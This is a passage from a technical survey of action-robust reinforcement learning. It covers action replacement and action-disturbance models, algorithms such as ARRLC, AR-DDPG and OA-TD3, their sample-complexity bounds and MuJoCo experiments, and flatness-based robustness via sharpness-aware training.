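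The reward and the transition must come from the same adversary action. Tessler and colleagues write the problem as a robust MDP with a minimum over a set of kernels and a separate set of rewards. Read literally, this lets the adversary combine the transition of one action with the reward of another. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and leads to an end state worth 10, while a second gives a reward of 5 and leads to an end state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the actions are worth 9 and 5. If the agent chooses the first and the adversary replaces it with the second with probability ρ = 0.1, the state is worth 0.9 · 9 + 0.1 · 5 = 8.6. If the adversary could combine the reward of 0 with the end state worth 0, the state would be worth only 8.1. An agent that could go instead to a state worth 8.4 would do so only in the second case.

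Minimizing over rewards and transitions separately therefore gives a larger set and, in general, a different problem. Tessler and colleagues prove their results by mapping the PR-MDP to a two-player game in which one action b determines both the reward and the transition. Their short argument for the equivalence with a robust MDP instead lets the adversary choose the dynamics and the reward directly, without requiring that both correspond to the same action. The equivalence holds if each reward stays paired with its transition.

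### Two ways to compute the policy

Value iteration solves the problem when the kernel is known. Tessler and colleagues concentrate on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating policies and improving them, because the methods that train neural networks for continuous control have the same structure. Their first scheme, Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration (PR-PI), repeats two steps:

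1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and compute the agent's best response to it.
2. Compute the values under this pair of policies, and let the adversary switch in each state to the action with the lowest value.

The first step is an ordinary MDP in which a known policy takes over with probability ρ. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) studies this problem on its own, with a known policy that need not be hostile. If that policy picks actions uniformly at random, the solution is the best policy for an agent that explores by acting at random with probability ρ. In the two-route example, half of the random actions are harmless, so the edge is worth 10 − 15ρ and the field 8 − 4ρ. The agent therefore changes route only at ρ = 2/11, twice the worst-case threshold.

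The second step only requires taking a minimum, because the agent's part of the sum doesn't depend on the adversary's choice. In a general two-player game, this step would be harder, since the adversary would have to solve a one-step max-min problem in every state.

In the two-route example with ρ = 0.2, if the adversary begins by going forward at both places and choosing "short" at the start, the agent's best response is to take the short route, and the start has a value of 10. The adversary then switches to "sideways" at both places. At the start it switches to "long", because the field still has the lower value under the old policies.

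In the second round, the edge is worth 4 and the field is worth 6.4. The agent switches to the long route, and the start is worth 6.4 because both sides now choose "long". The adversary then switches to "short" at the start. In the third round, the start is worth 0.8 · 6.4 + 0.2 · 4 = 5.92, and neither side has a reason to change. The values fall from round to round because the adversary improves and the agent always responds optimally.

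The second scheme, Soft PR-PI, moves the adversary only part of the way. It looks for the policy that lies furthest in the direction in which the return falls fastest, and mixes it into the adversary's current policy with weight η. Tessler and colleagues prove that this direction leads to the same policy that PR-PI would adopt outright, so the two schemes coincide when η = 1. In both, the largest error in the values shrinks in each round at least by the factor

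1 − η + γη

With γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 for η = 1 and 0.99 for η = 0.1. The error is therefore guaranteed to halve within 7 rounds when η = 1 and within 69 rounds when η = 0.1.

Tessler and colleagues expect the slower scheme to tolerate errors in the values better, as a similar method for ordinary MDPs does. They leave the proof to later work, because a small change in the adversary can greatly change the agent's best response. Near the threshold in the two-route example, a slight increase in the adversary's probability of going sideways makes the agent switch routes. Convergence also holds when the roles are swapped and the adversary responds optimally while the agent improves one step at a time.

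### Learning from samples

Both schemes require the solution of an MDP in every round, which is a problem when the kernel and the rewards are unknown. But the recursion needs only an ordinary average over next states. After a transition from s to s' with reward r, a learner can therefore move Q(s,a) towards

r + γ · ( (1−ρ) · max over a' of Q(s',a') + ρ · min over b of Q(s',b) )

Both the maximum and the minimum come from the agent's own table, as in robust Q-learning for the contamination set. No adversary has to act during training, but the agent must sometimes try harmful actions to learn how low their values are.

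*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) develops learning rules of this kind and proves that they converge to the optimal robust values when the takeover probability is constant. As that probability goes to zero, these values approach the optimal value function of the original MDP. The learned policies also performed well in random environments without attacks, particularly early in training. Convergence alone does not determine how much experience the agent will need.

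Liu and colleagues answer that question for problems with episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), keeps two estimates of every action value, one optimistic and one pessimistic. Each episode runs as follows:

1. At each step, the agent proposes the action with the highest optimistic value and the adversary the one with the lowest pessimistic value. The algorithm executes the adversary's proposal with probability ρ and the agent's otherwise.
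2. It counts how often each next state has followed each state-action pair, and turns the counts into an estimated transition table. It averages the observed rewards in the same way.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it recomputes both sets of values from this table with the recursion above. It adds a margin to the optimistic values and subtracts it from the pessimistic ones. The margin shrinks as the number of visits grows.

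Optimism leads the agent to try actions that might be good, and pessimism leads the adversary to try actions that might be disastrous. With high probability, the optimal robust value is below the optimistic estimate, and the worst-case value of the current policy is above the pessimistic one. The difference between the two estimates at the start of an episode therefore limits how far the policy can be from optimal. Liu and colleagues call the interval between them a certificate, and the algorithm returns the policy with the narrowest one. With the same high probability, that policy's expected return under replacement is at least the lower end of its interval.

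ARRLC is model-based because it estimates a transition kernel, but it needs no simulator, since the adversary acts through the agent's own controls and the physics never changes. Training on a real machine would still have a drawback, because about a fraction ρ of all training steps would go to actions picked for their low value.

### How much experience is enough

Up to logarithmic factors, ARRLC finds a policy within ε of the optimal robust value after a number of episodes of the order

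SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε

Liu and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the gap between the optimal robust value and the worst-case value of the policy in use, summed over K episodes. It is at most on the order of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, again up to logarithmic factors. The leading terms of both bounds match the known lower bounds for ordinary MDPs, which are SAH³/ε² episodes and a regret of √(SAH³K). No algorithm can beat these lower bounds on every problem.

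A general algorithm for two-player games could also train the agent, but Liu and colleagues report that the best available ones need A or H² times as much experience. In a general game, the outcome can depend on both players' actions, so with A actions each, the algorithm has to account for A² combinations in every state. A PR-MDP needs only a table with one row per state-action pair, because only the executed action affects the outcome.

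The match with the lower bounds holds over a narrower range of ε than Liu and colleagues state. The leading term of the first formula exceeds the second term only when ε is below 1/S, whereas they give the condition as H/S. For a grid with 48 cells, 4 actions and 100 steps, this means an accuracy of about 0.02 on a return of up to 100. At that accuracy, the formula gives more than 400 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds describe how the amount of experience needed grows, but a practitioner could not use them to plan a training run.

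The lower bounds also come from the case ρ = 0, in which a PR-MDP is an ordinary MDP. They show that no algorithm can do better for all values of ρ at once, but not how hard the problem is at a particular positive ρ. At ρ = 1, for example, the agent never controls anything, so every policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn. In the journal version, which has the same title, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that action-robust learning has the same sample-complexity barriers as standard learning and adds no complexity. The upper bound supports the claim of no added complexity in the limit of high accuracy, but showing that the barriers are the same would require a lower bound for each positive ρ.

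Liu and colleagues offer a model-free algorithm, AR-UCBH, for learners without room for a transition table. It keeps the optimistic and pessimistic values but updates them only for the state-action pairs the agent visits, directly from each observed reward and next state. These updates are slower and less stable than recomputing every value from a table, so the algorithm changes its action in a state only if the new one raises the guaranteed lower limit.

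AR-UCBH needs on the order of SAH⁵/ε² episodes, and its regret grows like √(SAH⁵K). The first bound has an additional factor of H² compared with ARRLC's, which is 10,000 when an episode has 100 steps. But AR-UCBH doesn't store transition counts, which take up 921,600 entries in ARRLC for the 48-cell grid, compared with 19,200 for one table of action values.

### Tests with replaced actions

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on two small problems, with ρ = 0.2 in training and 100 steps per episode. Cliff Walking, which Hwang and Hong also used, is a 4 by 12 grid with a cliff in the bottom row between the start and the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. In Inverted Pendulum, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up.

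After training, they replaced the agent's action with probability p. The replacement was either a random action or the action of a fixed adversary, which always stepped down in the grid and pushed the cart left with a force of 0.5 newtons. For each setting they averaged the reward over 100 episodes. ARRLC earned much more overall than ORLC, a non-robust algorithm with a similar structure.

Robustness helps in the cliff task because the shortest path passes through ten cells that border the cliff. If the adversary forces a step down with probability 0.2 at each of them, the agent gets past all ten in only about 11% of attempts (0.8 to the power of 10). If random actions replace the agent's at the same rate, a step down has probability 0.05 and the agent gets past all ten about 60% of the time. One row higher, a single step down only takes the agent to the row beside the cliff, and it can climb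 back in a few extra moves.

ARRLC also converged faster than the learning rule from *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*. Both methods are meant to learn the same robust values, so the comparison is about how quickly they learn them. ARRLC's advantage is plausible because it reuses all its past experience whenever it recomputes the values.

These tests are milder than the worst case in the definition, because the fixed adversaries ignore the state. Stepping down is the most harmful move beside the cliff, but a constant push to the left can help balance the pole whenever the cart should move left anyway. The pendulum scores are therefore an upper limit on the worst-case return. Both problems are also small, and ARRLC must visit the same states repeatedly to fill its table.

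## Adding a disturbance to the action

Action replacement is a poor model of a motor that is always slightly weak, because the chosen action still takes full effect with probability 1−ρ. For continuous actions, Tessler and colleagues define a second problem, the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), in which the adversary interferes at every step but only to a limited degree. If the agent chooses action a and the adversary chooses b, the environment executes

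u = (1−α)a + αb

and the reward and next state depend on u. The mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, is the perturbation budget. The set of actions must be convex, so that a mixture of two valid actions is also valid. Motor torques between fixed limits meet this condition.

Suppose valid actions run from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1. If the agent chooses 0, the executed action lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If it chooses 1, the executed action lies between 0.8 and 1. Even an adversary that always chooses 0 reduces the agent's control, because it shrinks every action by a tenth.

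### Why the best policy may have to be random

Under action replacement, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Tessler and colleagues show that this is not always true in the NR-MDP, using an example with a single state, actions from −1 to 1, and reward u². The two extreme actions are best. With α = 0.1, an agent that always chooses 1 faces an adversary that always chooses −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. No other fixed action guarantees more.

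An agent that flips a coin between 1 and −1 does better. Its average reward is

½ · (0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½ · (−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b²

which is lowest at b = 0, where it equals 0.81. No policy can guarantee more than this, because the adversary can always choose 0.

Expanding the square shows where the difference comes from:

u² = (1−α)²a² + 2α(1−α)ab + α²b²

The middle term depends on both the action a and the disturbance. An adversary that can predict a makes the term negative by choosing a disturbance with the opposite sign, but if the sign of a is random, the term averages to zero. The term does not arise in action replacement, where the adversary replaces the action instead of adding to it.

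The agent does not need to randomise if Q(s,u) is a concave function of u, because it can replace a random action with its average and do at least as well against every b. Randomising can help when good actions lie on either side of bad ones. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, an adversary that knows which side the robot will take can push it towards the obstacle.

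### A max-min problem in every state

The dependence between the two choices also complicates the computation. Under action replacement, the adversary can improve its policy by taking the action with the lowest value, whatever the agent does. In the NR-MDP, each improvement step requires solving

max over distributions of a, of min over b of E[ Q(s, (1−α)a + αb) ]

in every state, where E is the average over the agent's random choice. Tessler and colleagues note that with exact solutions the values still converge, with the error shrinking at least by the factor γ in each round.

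If the agent and the adversary take turns playing best responses, they can cycle forever. In the example, if the agent chooses 1, the adversary responds with −1. The agent then switches to −1, which makes the executed action −1 and the reward 1. The adversary responds with 1, which lowers the reward to 0.64, and the agent switches back to 1, so the reward never settles at 0.81.

### Environments near the chosen action

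The NR-MDP protects against environments in which the chosen action has the effect of a nearby one. If the agent chooses a, the adversary can make the next state follow P(·|s,u) for any u = (1−α)a + αb, or a random mixture of these distributions. The reward is always computed with the same u as the next state.

A disturbance can eliminate the nominal outcome entirely, which replacement cannot do. The robot whose foot always lands a centimetre short is outside the uncertainty set for replaced actions, but it is in the NR-MDP's set if a slightly different torque within the budget makes the nominal robot's foot land there. However, a small α rules out a sudden full-force command in the wrong direction, which the replacement model allows with probability ρ.

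The adversary chooses b without seeing which action the agent has drawn, so the same b applies to every action the agent might take in that state. The uncertainty set is therefore s-rectangular but generally not sa-rectangular, which is consistent with the agent's need to randomise. Like other rectangular sets, it contains unrealistic combinations of disturbances, such as a motor that errs to the left in one state and to the right in the next.

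### Changed masses and constant forces

Tessler and colleagues relate the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force and to uncertain mass, since a heavier robot behaves as if a force were acting against it. A cart on a straight track shows how far this holds. Let v be its velocity, m its nominal mass, h the length of a time step, and u the applied force, between −1 and 1. After one step the velocity is

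v' = v + hu/m

If the real mass is M, the same command changes the velocity by hu/M, which is what the nominal cart does under the smaller force (m/M)u. The adversary reproduces this by choosing

b = u · ( 1 − (1 − m/M)/α )

For a heavier cart, this choice is valid at every force if m/M is at least 1−2α, so with α = 0.1 the NR-MDP covers carts up to 25% heavier. It covers a cart that is 10% lighter only for commands up to about 47% of full force, because at full force that cart accelerates faster than the nominal cart can.

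The adversary can also reproduce a constant headwind in some cases. If the headwind opposes the cart with a tenth of the maximum force, the adversary must choose b = u − 1, which is valid whenever the agent does not push backwards.

The worst-case value is then a lower bound on the return on the real cart if two conditions hold. The policy must be deterministic, because the required b depends on u. The reward must also not depend directly on the force. If the reward includes a penalty for energy use, the penalty on the real cart depends on the full command u, while the penalty in the NR-MDP depends on the smaller executed force.

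A faulty position sensor does not fit this description, because the cart still responds to forces as before. Suppose the sensor is off by 0.1 metres and the controller applies a force of 5 per metre of distance from its target. The force is then off by 0.5, but α = 0.1 allows an error of at most 0.2. If the controller applied a force of 1 per metre, the force would be off by only 0.1. This error depends on the policy, so no fixed α below 1 describes the fault for all policies.

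Action disturbances are more strictly limited in imitating changes to parts without a motor. Suppose the cart pulls a trailer on a spring. The trailer's acceleration in a time step depends on its mass and on how far the spring is stretched at the start of that step. A heavier trailer accelerates more slowly, but changing the force on the cart does not alter the trailer's acceleration until the next step. The model with the heavier trailer is therefore outside the set even for α = 1. Similarly, Hopper has only three motors, all in its leg, so disturbing their torques can only approximate a change in the mass of its torso.

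### Two policies and one critic

Tessler and colleagues train policies for both criteria with action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG). It has an actor network μ that supplies the agent's action, an adversary network ν that supplies the disturbance, and a critic network that estimates action values under the two policies together. For the NR-MDP, training works as follows:

1. In state s, the environment executes (1−α)μ(s) + αν(s) plus exploration noise. The replay buffer stores the executed action, the reward and the next state.
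2. For each stored transition, the critic's estimate Q(s,u) moves towards r + γQ(s', (1−α)μ(s') + αν(s')).
3. The actor's parameters θ move in the direction that raises Q, which is (1−α) · E[ ∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_u Q(s,u) ].
4. After N updates of the actor, the adversary's parameters φ take one step that lowers Q, against the gradient α · E[ ∇_φ ν(s) · ∇_u Q(s,u) ].

Here ∇ denotes a gradient. Both gradients use the slope of Q at the same mixed action, u = (1−α)μ(s) + αν(s). For action replacement, the environment executes either μ(s) or ν(s), the critic's target averages the values of these two actions, and each network's gradient uses the slope of Q at that network's own action.

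These small steps can avoid the endless switching in the example but still miss the best policy. If the executed action starts out positive, the actor moves to 1 and the adversary to −1, and both stay there. The agent then earns 0.64, because a deterministic actor cannot choose its action by coin flip, which would guarantee 0.81. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that searching only deterministic policies is suboptimal here and treat AR-DDPG as a heuristic for the NR-MDP.

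### Experiments with AR-DDPG

Tessler and colleagues first compared settings on Hopper. They tried α = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, between 2 and 20 actor updates per adversary update, and three exploration schemes, one of them without noise. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and tested the final policies for 100 episodes without an adversary, at masses not used in training.

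Action replacement worked best when the replacement probability ρ, here written α, was between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could radically alter its results. Even without exploration noise, the agent trained with action replacement beat ordinary DDPG, which suggests that the adversary's actions provided enough exploration.

Tessler and colleagues then applied the chosen settings, with α = 0.1 for both criteria, to other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. Both versions of AR-DDPG beat DDPG in most tasks, even without perturbations. Action replacement did better than the NR-MDP on Hopper but not on every task. On InvertedPendulum, it did worse than ordinary DDPG. They suggest that the settings from Hopper may not have suited this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

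Strengthening the adversary also reduced performance in a test of action replacement, where the adversary was updated more often than the actor. In theory, this should lead to the same solution. The total number of training steps was fixed, so the actor received fewer updates, which may explain part of the drop.

### Learning from disturbances without executing them

In a test directly relevant to training on a real machine, Tessler and colleagues let the actor alone collect the data, while the critic's targets and the actor's updates still included the adversary. Most of the improvement remained for the NR-MDP, and executing the disturbances added only a little stability. For action replacement, the improvement disappeared unless the adversary also acted in the environment.

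A plausible reason is the distance between the two players' actions. A small disturbance keeps the executed action close to the actor's, where ordinary exploration noise already provides data. A replacement action may be far away, so the critic must extrapolate its value unless the environment sometimes executes it.

The result comes from simulation and shows an effect on average returns, not that training is safe. If it carries over to real machines, a trainer could prepare a robot for small torque errors without deliberately commanding harmful ones, though the robot would still make mistakes while exploring. Preparing it for replaced actions would mean executing some of the harmful actions, each of which could damage the robot.

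Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and coauthors introduced in 2017, instead trains a second learner to apply external forces to the robot. These forces can act on parts without motors, such as the trailer in the cart example, so RARL can prepare an agent for disturbances that the NR-MDP cannot represent. But applying them usually requires a controllable simulator, because something would have to physically push a real robot, whereas software can alter its motor commands.

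### Optimising against the worst disturbance

AR-DDPG needs a second policy network, and training two opposing policies at once can be unstable. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the worst disturbance from the action values. In this model the environment executes a + δ, where each component of δ is at most ε in size. Unlike in the NR-MDP, the size of the allowed disturbance does not depend on a.

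For a deterministic policy μ, their robust critic uses the target

r + γ · min over δ of Q_adv(s', μ(s') + δ)

which includes the effect of further disturbances at all later steps. The update is a contraction while the policy is fixed, and the values it converges to are those under the policy's worst adversary. The policy then changes to maximise its value under the worst δ. With exact computation, Nie and colleagues prove that alternating these steps leads to an optimal policy. Their printed proof represents the best choice as a single action, which the squared-reward example shows is not always enough, but the same approach works if the policy may randomise.

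OA-TD3 ("optimal adversary" TD3) applies this idea to TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. OA-TD3 adds the robust critic and finds δ with 15 to 20 gradient steps. During training it executes only its own actions plus exploration noise, much as in Tessler and colleagues' test.

The policy follows a weighted sum of two gradients, one for the ordinary value and one for the robust value. When they conflict, the method removes the part of each that opposes the other. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1) have the average (0, 0.5), which does not improve the first objective. After the correction they become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with the average (0.25, 0.75), which improves both.

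Nie and colleagues trained each method with at least ten random seeds. The budget ε was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other robots, with actions scaled between −1 and 1. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest of four attacks. In the column for NR-MDP and PR-MDP training, they report the higher of the two scores in each test.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | NR-MDP or PR-MDP training | OA-TD3 |
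|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 had the highest average in every column of Nie and colleagues' results, but its lead was often small under the strongest attack, which chose disturbances using a robust critic trained separately for each policy. Under that attack on Walker2d, OA-TD3 scored 1,172 with a standard error of 317, and the older action-robust training scored 1,070 with a standard error of 229. OA-TD3's advantage was clearer under a weaker attack that minimises the ordinary action values, where it scored 4,006 on Walker2d and TD3 scored 1,938. A better attack could still lower the scores, as happened in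 the tests with false observations.

Without an attack, the older action-robust training did worse than TD3 in all four tasks, by 9% on Hopper and 87% on Ant. By contrast, Tessler and colleagues found that it often improves ordinary performance, although Kuang and colleagues also saw losses when they compared it with SCPO. Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, so poor transfer to other tasks may account for some of the gap.

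The idea also improved PPO. On Hopper, the version with the robust critic scored 2,575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,473 for PPO. A version that used ordinary action values to judge the disturbance, and so ignored later disturbances, scored 1,852.

Searching for the worst disturbance takes computing time. On Walker2d, a full training run took 5.4 hours with OA-TD3 and 1.9 hours with TD3. However, when evaluated without an attack, OA-TD3 matched TD3's final return after about half as many environment steps. On a real robot, that saving would matter more than the extra computation.

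### Fine-tuning a policy learned from logged data

A policy trained only on logged data is particularly vulnerable to action disturbances. Suppose a motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque. To obtain a torque of 0.6, the agent must command about 0.86. But many offline methods keep the policy close to the actions in the log, because they can't check the value of other actions. If the log contains only commands near 0.6 in that state, this restriction discourages the larger command that the agent needs.

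*Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) lets the agent continue learning in a disturbed environment. The disturbance multiplies each motor command by a factor that stays constant throughout an episode. The factor is between 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant. For the cart, a factor of 0.7 has the same effect as a mass 43% above nominal.

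Ayabe and colleagues first train the agent on logs of expert behaviour, using TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that penalises departures from the logged actions. They then search for harmful disturbances with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Finally, they train the agent online for a million steps with ordinary TD3, while the disturbance affects its actions with probability q. They drop the penalty at this stage because it slowed adaptation. Optimising the disturbances against the original policy avoids a new search at every step, but the disturbances may become less harmful as the policy changes.

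The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The first number in each cell is the score without disturbances, and the second is the score when an adversarial disturbance affects every action.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Online from scratch, adversarial disturbances | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
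| Fine-tuning without disturbances | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning with random disturbances | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Fine-tuning with adversarial disturbances | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

The comparison with undisturbed fine-tuning separates the effect of the disturbances from that of extra online experience. On Hopper, undisturbed fine-tuning raised the score under attack only from 13.7 to 16.7, while adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 83.5. However, adversarial fine-tuning also lowered the Hopper score without disturbances from 111.1 to 84.3. Fine-tuning with random disturbances preserved more of the ordinary performance but protected less against adversarial disturbances.

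To reduce this loss, Ayabe and colleagues also adjust q, the probability of a disturbance, during training. They raise it when a smoothed average of the agent's score improves and lower it when the average falls, each time by a constant multiple of the change. Unless q reaches 0 or 1, it therefore depends only on its starting value and how much the average has changed since then.

After 3 million steps, this schedule gave higher scores without disturbances than one that raised q steadily, and similar scores under attack. On Hopper, the adaptive agent scored 97.5 without disturbances and 81.5 under attack, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 for the agent trained with the steady schedule. But the adaptive agent's score without disturbances was 100.2 after 1 million steps and 75.0 after 2 million, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on when training stops.

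Unlike OA-TD3, this method executes the harmful disturbances. It needs no control over the physics, because software can scale the motor commands, but a real robot would have to withstand the resulting falls. Ayabe and colleagues note that their disturbances do not cover delays or saturation, where a motor cannot exceed some limit. With a delay, the next state depends on earlier commands as well as the current one, so an agent that reacts only to the current state may lack the information to compensate.

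## Perturbing the policy itself

A policy perturbation changes the action probabilities π(a|s) or the parameters that produce them, whereas action replacement and action disturbance change an action the agent has already drawn. An adversary can change the probabilities in each state separately, but changing a single weight usually alters the agent's actions in many states.

### Sets of action probabilities

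An uncertainty set around a policy contains the policies that the environment might execute in place of the intended policy π. For action replacement, the set consists of the mixtures (1−ρ)π + ρν, where ν is any policy. Liu and colleagues relate this set to the total variation ball, which contains every policy within distance ρ of π in every state. The ball contains all the mixtures because the distance between π and a mixture is ρ · TV(π,ν), which is at most ρ.

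The ball also contains policies that are not mixtures. A mixture keeps at least a fraction 1−ρ of each action's original probability, but in the ball, as in a total variation ball of kernels, the adversary may take all the probability it moves from the best outcome.

In the signal example, suppose the agent matches with probability 0.631, waits with probability 0.284 and errs with probability 0.085. It earns 0.631 + 0.6 · 0.284 = 0.801 per step. With ρ = 0.1, the worst mixture replaces a tenth of all its actions with mistakes and earns 0.9 · 0.801 = 0.721. The worst policy in the ball instead moves 0.1 of probability from matches to mistakes and earns 0.701. Its probability of matching falls to 0.531, whereas under any mixture it would be at least 0.568.

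For an agent that always matches, both sets give 0.9. The two sets coincide for every deterministic policy, because such a policy puts all its probability on one action. They also share an optimal policy. Some deterministic policy is optimal against the mixtures, and it guarantees the same value against the ball. No policy can guarantee more against the ball than against the mixtures, so this policy is optimal against the ball too. The choice between the sets therefore matters only if the agent has to act randomly, for example to explore.

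A KL ball contains the policies π̃ with KL(π̃‖π) ≤ ε in every state. It excludes every policy that takes an action to which π gives probability 0. If the agent always matches, the ball contains only that policy, whatever the radius, and offers no protection against mistakes. For a random policy, Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the worst member of the ball has the form

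π̃(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( −Q(s,a)/λ )

where the radius determines λ. In the signal example, a radius of 0.02 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. The worst policy then matches with probability 0.55, waits with 0.31 and errs with 0.14.

| Intended policy | Unperturbed reward | Worst mixture, ρ = 0.1 | Worst in total variation ball, radius 0.1 | Worst in KL ball, radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
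| Matches with probability 0.631 | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.701 | 0.738 |
| Always matches | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

A Gaussian policy can take any action, but the protection still depends on how random the policy is. For a single motor torque, the largest shift of the mean within a given KL radius is proportional to the standard deviation. The agent can therefore weaken the adversary by acting less randomly, without becoming more robust to a motor error of a given size.

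Smirnova and colleagues use the KL ball to guard against errors in value estimates, not against a changed environment. The radius shrinks as the agent visits a state more often, so their method converges to the ordinary optimal policy. They tested a version of SAC on simulated Hopper and Walker2D robots. Over 100 test episodes, the standard deviation of the return was 76% and 78% lower than with ordinary SAC, while the average return changed by less than 2%. The tests did not vary the robots' physics, so the result does not show robustness to new dynamics.

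### How a change in weights changes the actions

Suppose a controller pushes a cart with the force u = −3x − 4v, where x is the cart's distance from its target and v is its velocity. If the weights −3 and −4 change by w₁ and w₂, the force changes by w₁x + w₂v. This change is zero when the cart rests at its target, and it grows with distance and speed. For a neural network, a small weight change w shifts the mean action in state s by approximately M(s)w, where the Jacobian matrix M(s) contains the slope of each component of the action with respect to each weight.

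The same w applies in every state, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. An NR-MDP adversary can choose a new disturbance in each state, but here the shifts in different states depend on each other. This makes the adversary weaker, though it can make the perturbation more realistic. For example, a cart that is 25% heavier responds to every force as the nominal cart responds to 80% of it, which has the same effect as changing the weights to −2.4 and −3.2, a change of length 1. If no weight change of up to that length lowers the return, the heavier cart's return is at least as high as the nominal cart's, provided that the force stays within its limits and the reward does not depend on it.

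No change to these two weights can reproduce a constant headwind, however, because the wind pushes the cart even when x and v are both zero.

### Training for a flat optimum

A maximum of the return is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the return, and sharp if they lower it a lot. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ, and the return is 10 − 100θ² near θ = 0 and 9 − (θ−3)² near θ = 3. Ordinary training selects the sharp peak at θ = 0 because its return is higher by 1. But if the weight may change by up to 0.2, the return can fall to 6 at the sharp peak and only to 8.96 at the flat one.

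Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which comes from supervised learning, looks for weights with a good worst case of this kind. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with PPO. For each batch of experience, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient g of PPO's objective at the current weights θ.
2. It moves the weights a fixed distance d in the direction that makes the objective worse fastest.
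3. It computes the gradient again at these worse weights.
4. It goes back to θ and updates the weights with the second gradient.

To first order, this subtracts d · ‖g‖ from the objective the agent maximises, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, so it penalises steep slopes. The agent never acts with the worse policy, because both gradients use the same recorded experience. SAM needs no control over the physics and no extra interaction, but it roughly doubles the computation per update. On Hopper, SAM+PPO took 590 seconds to reach an average return of 3,000, compared with 547 for PPO and 2,411 for RARL.

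Lee and Yoon illustrate the effect with a robot that must reach a goal beyond two obstacles. PPO takes the shortest path, through a narrow gap between them. SAM+PPO avoids the gap and stays farther from the obstacles, much as a robust agent takes the long route in the two-route example.

### The theorem and its gaps

Lee and Yoon also try to prove that flatness implies robustness to changed actions. They call a maximum E-flat if the return stays exactly the same for all weight changes of length up to E and falls for some longer one. A policy is Δ-action robust if the return stays exactly the same when an action shift of size up to Δ occurs at every step, and falls for some larger shift. They assume a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance and a mean that depends smoothly on the weights. Their proposition states that an E-flat maximum is Δ*-action robust, with

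Δ* ≤ ‖M‖ · E + O(E²)

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a weight change, and the last term is negligible for small E.

The central step of the proof is sound. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian has the same effect as adding that shift to every action drawn from it. If a weight change leaves the return unchanged, the action shifts it produces also leave the return unchanged.

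But the inequality gives only an upper bound on Δ*, which even Δ* = 0 satisfies, and a guarantee of robustness requires a lower bound. The argument also covers only action shifts that a single weight change can produce, while an adversary may choose a different shift at every step. Suppose the return is 1 − (u₁ − u₂)², where u₁ and u₂ are two successive actions, and the policy's only weight, θ, sets both to the same value. The return is then 1 for every θ, so the maximum is flat. Yet an adversary that shifts one action by 0.1 and the other by −0.1 lowers the return to 0.96.

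Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) fix part of this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They let the return fall by a limited amount within the flat region, since a smooth peak is rarely flat all the way across. They also assume that the Jacobian has full row rank, so some weight change can produce any given small shift of the action. The cart's controller violates this assumption when the cart rests at its target. Their episodes consist of a single decision, so an adversary cannot combine different shifts at different steps. That gap remains in longer problems, and their bound on the size of the shift is still an upper bound.

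Ackermann and colleagues developed the argument for language models, where an action is a whole reply. They acknowledge that it assumes Gaussian actions and a distance between actions, which is hard to define for text. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also applies SAM to language models, citing Lee and Yoon's results as a reason to expect benefits.

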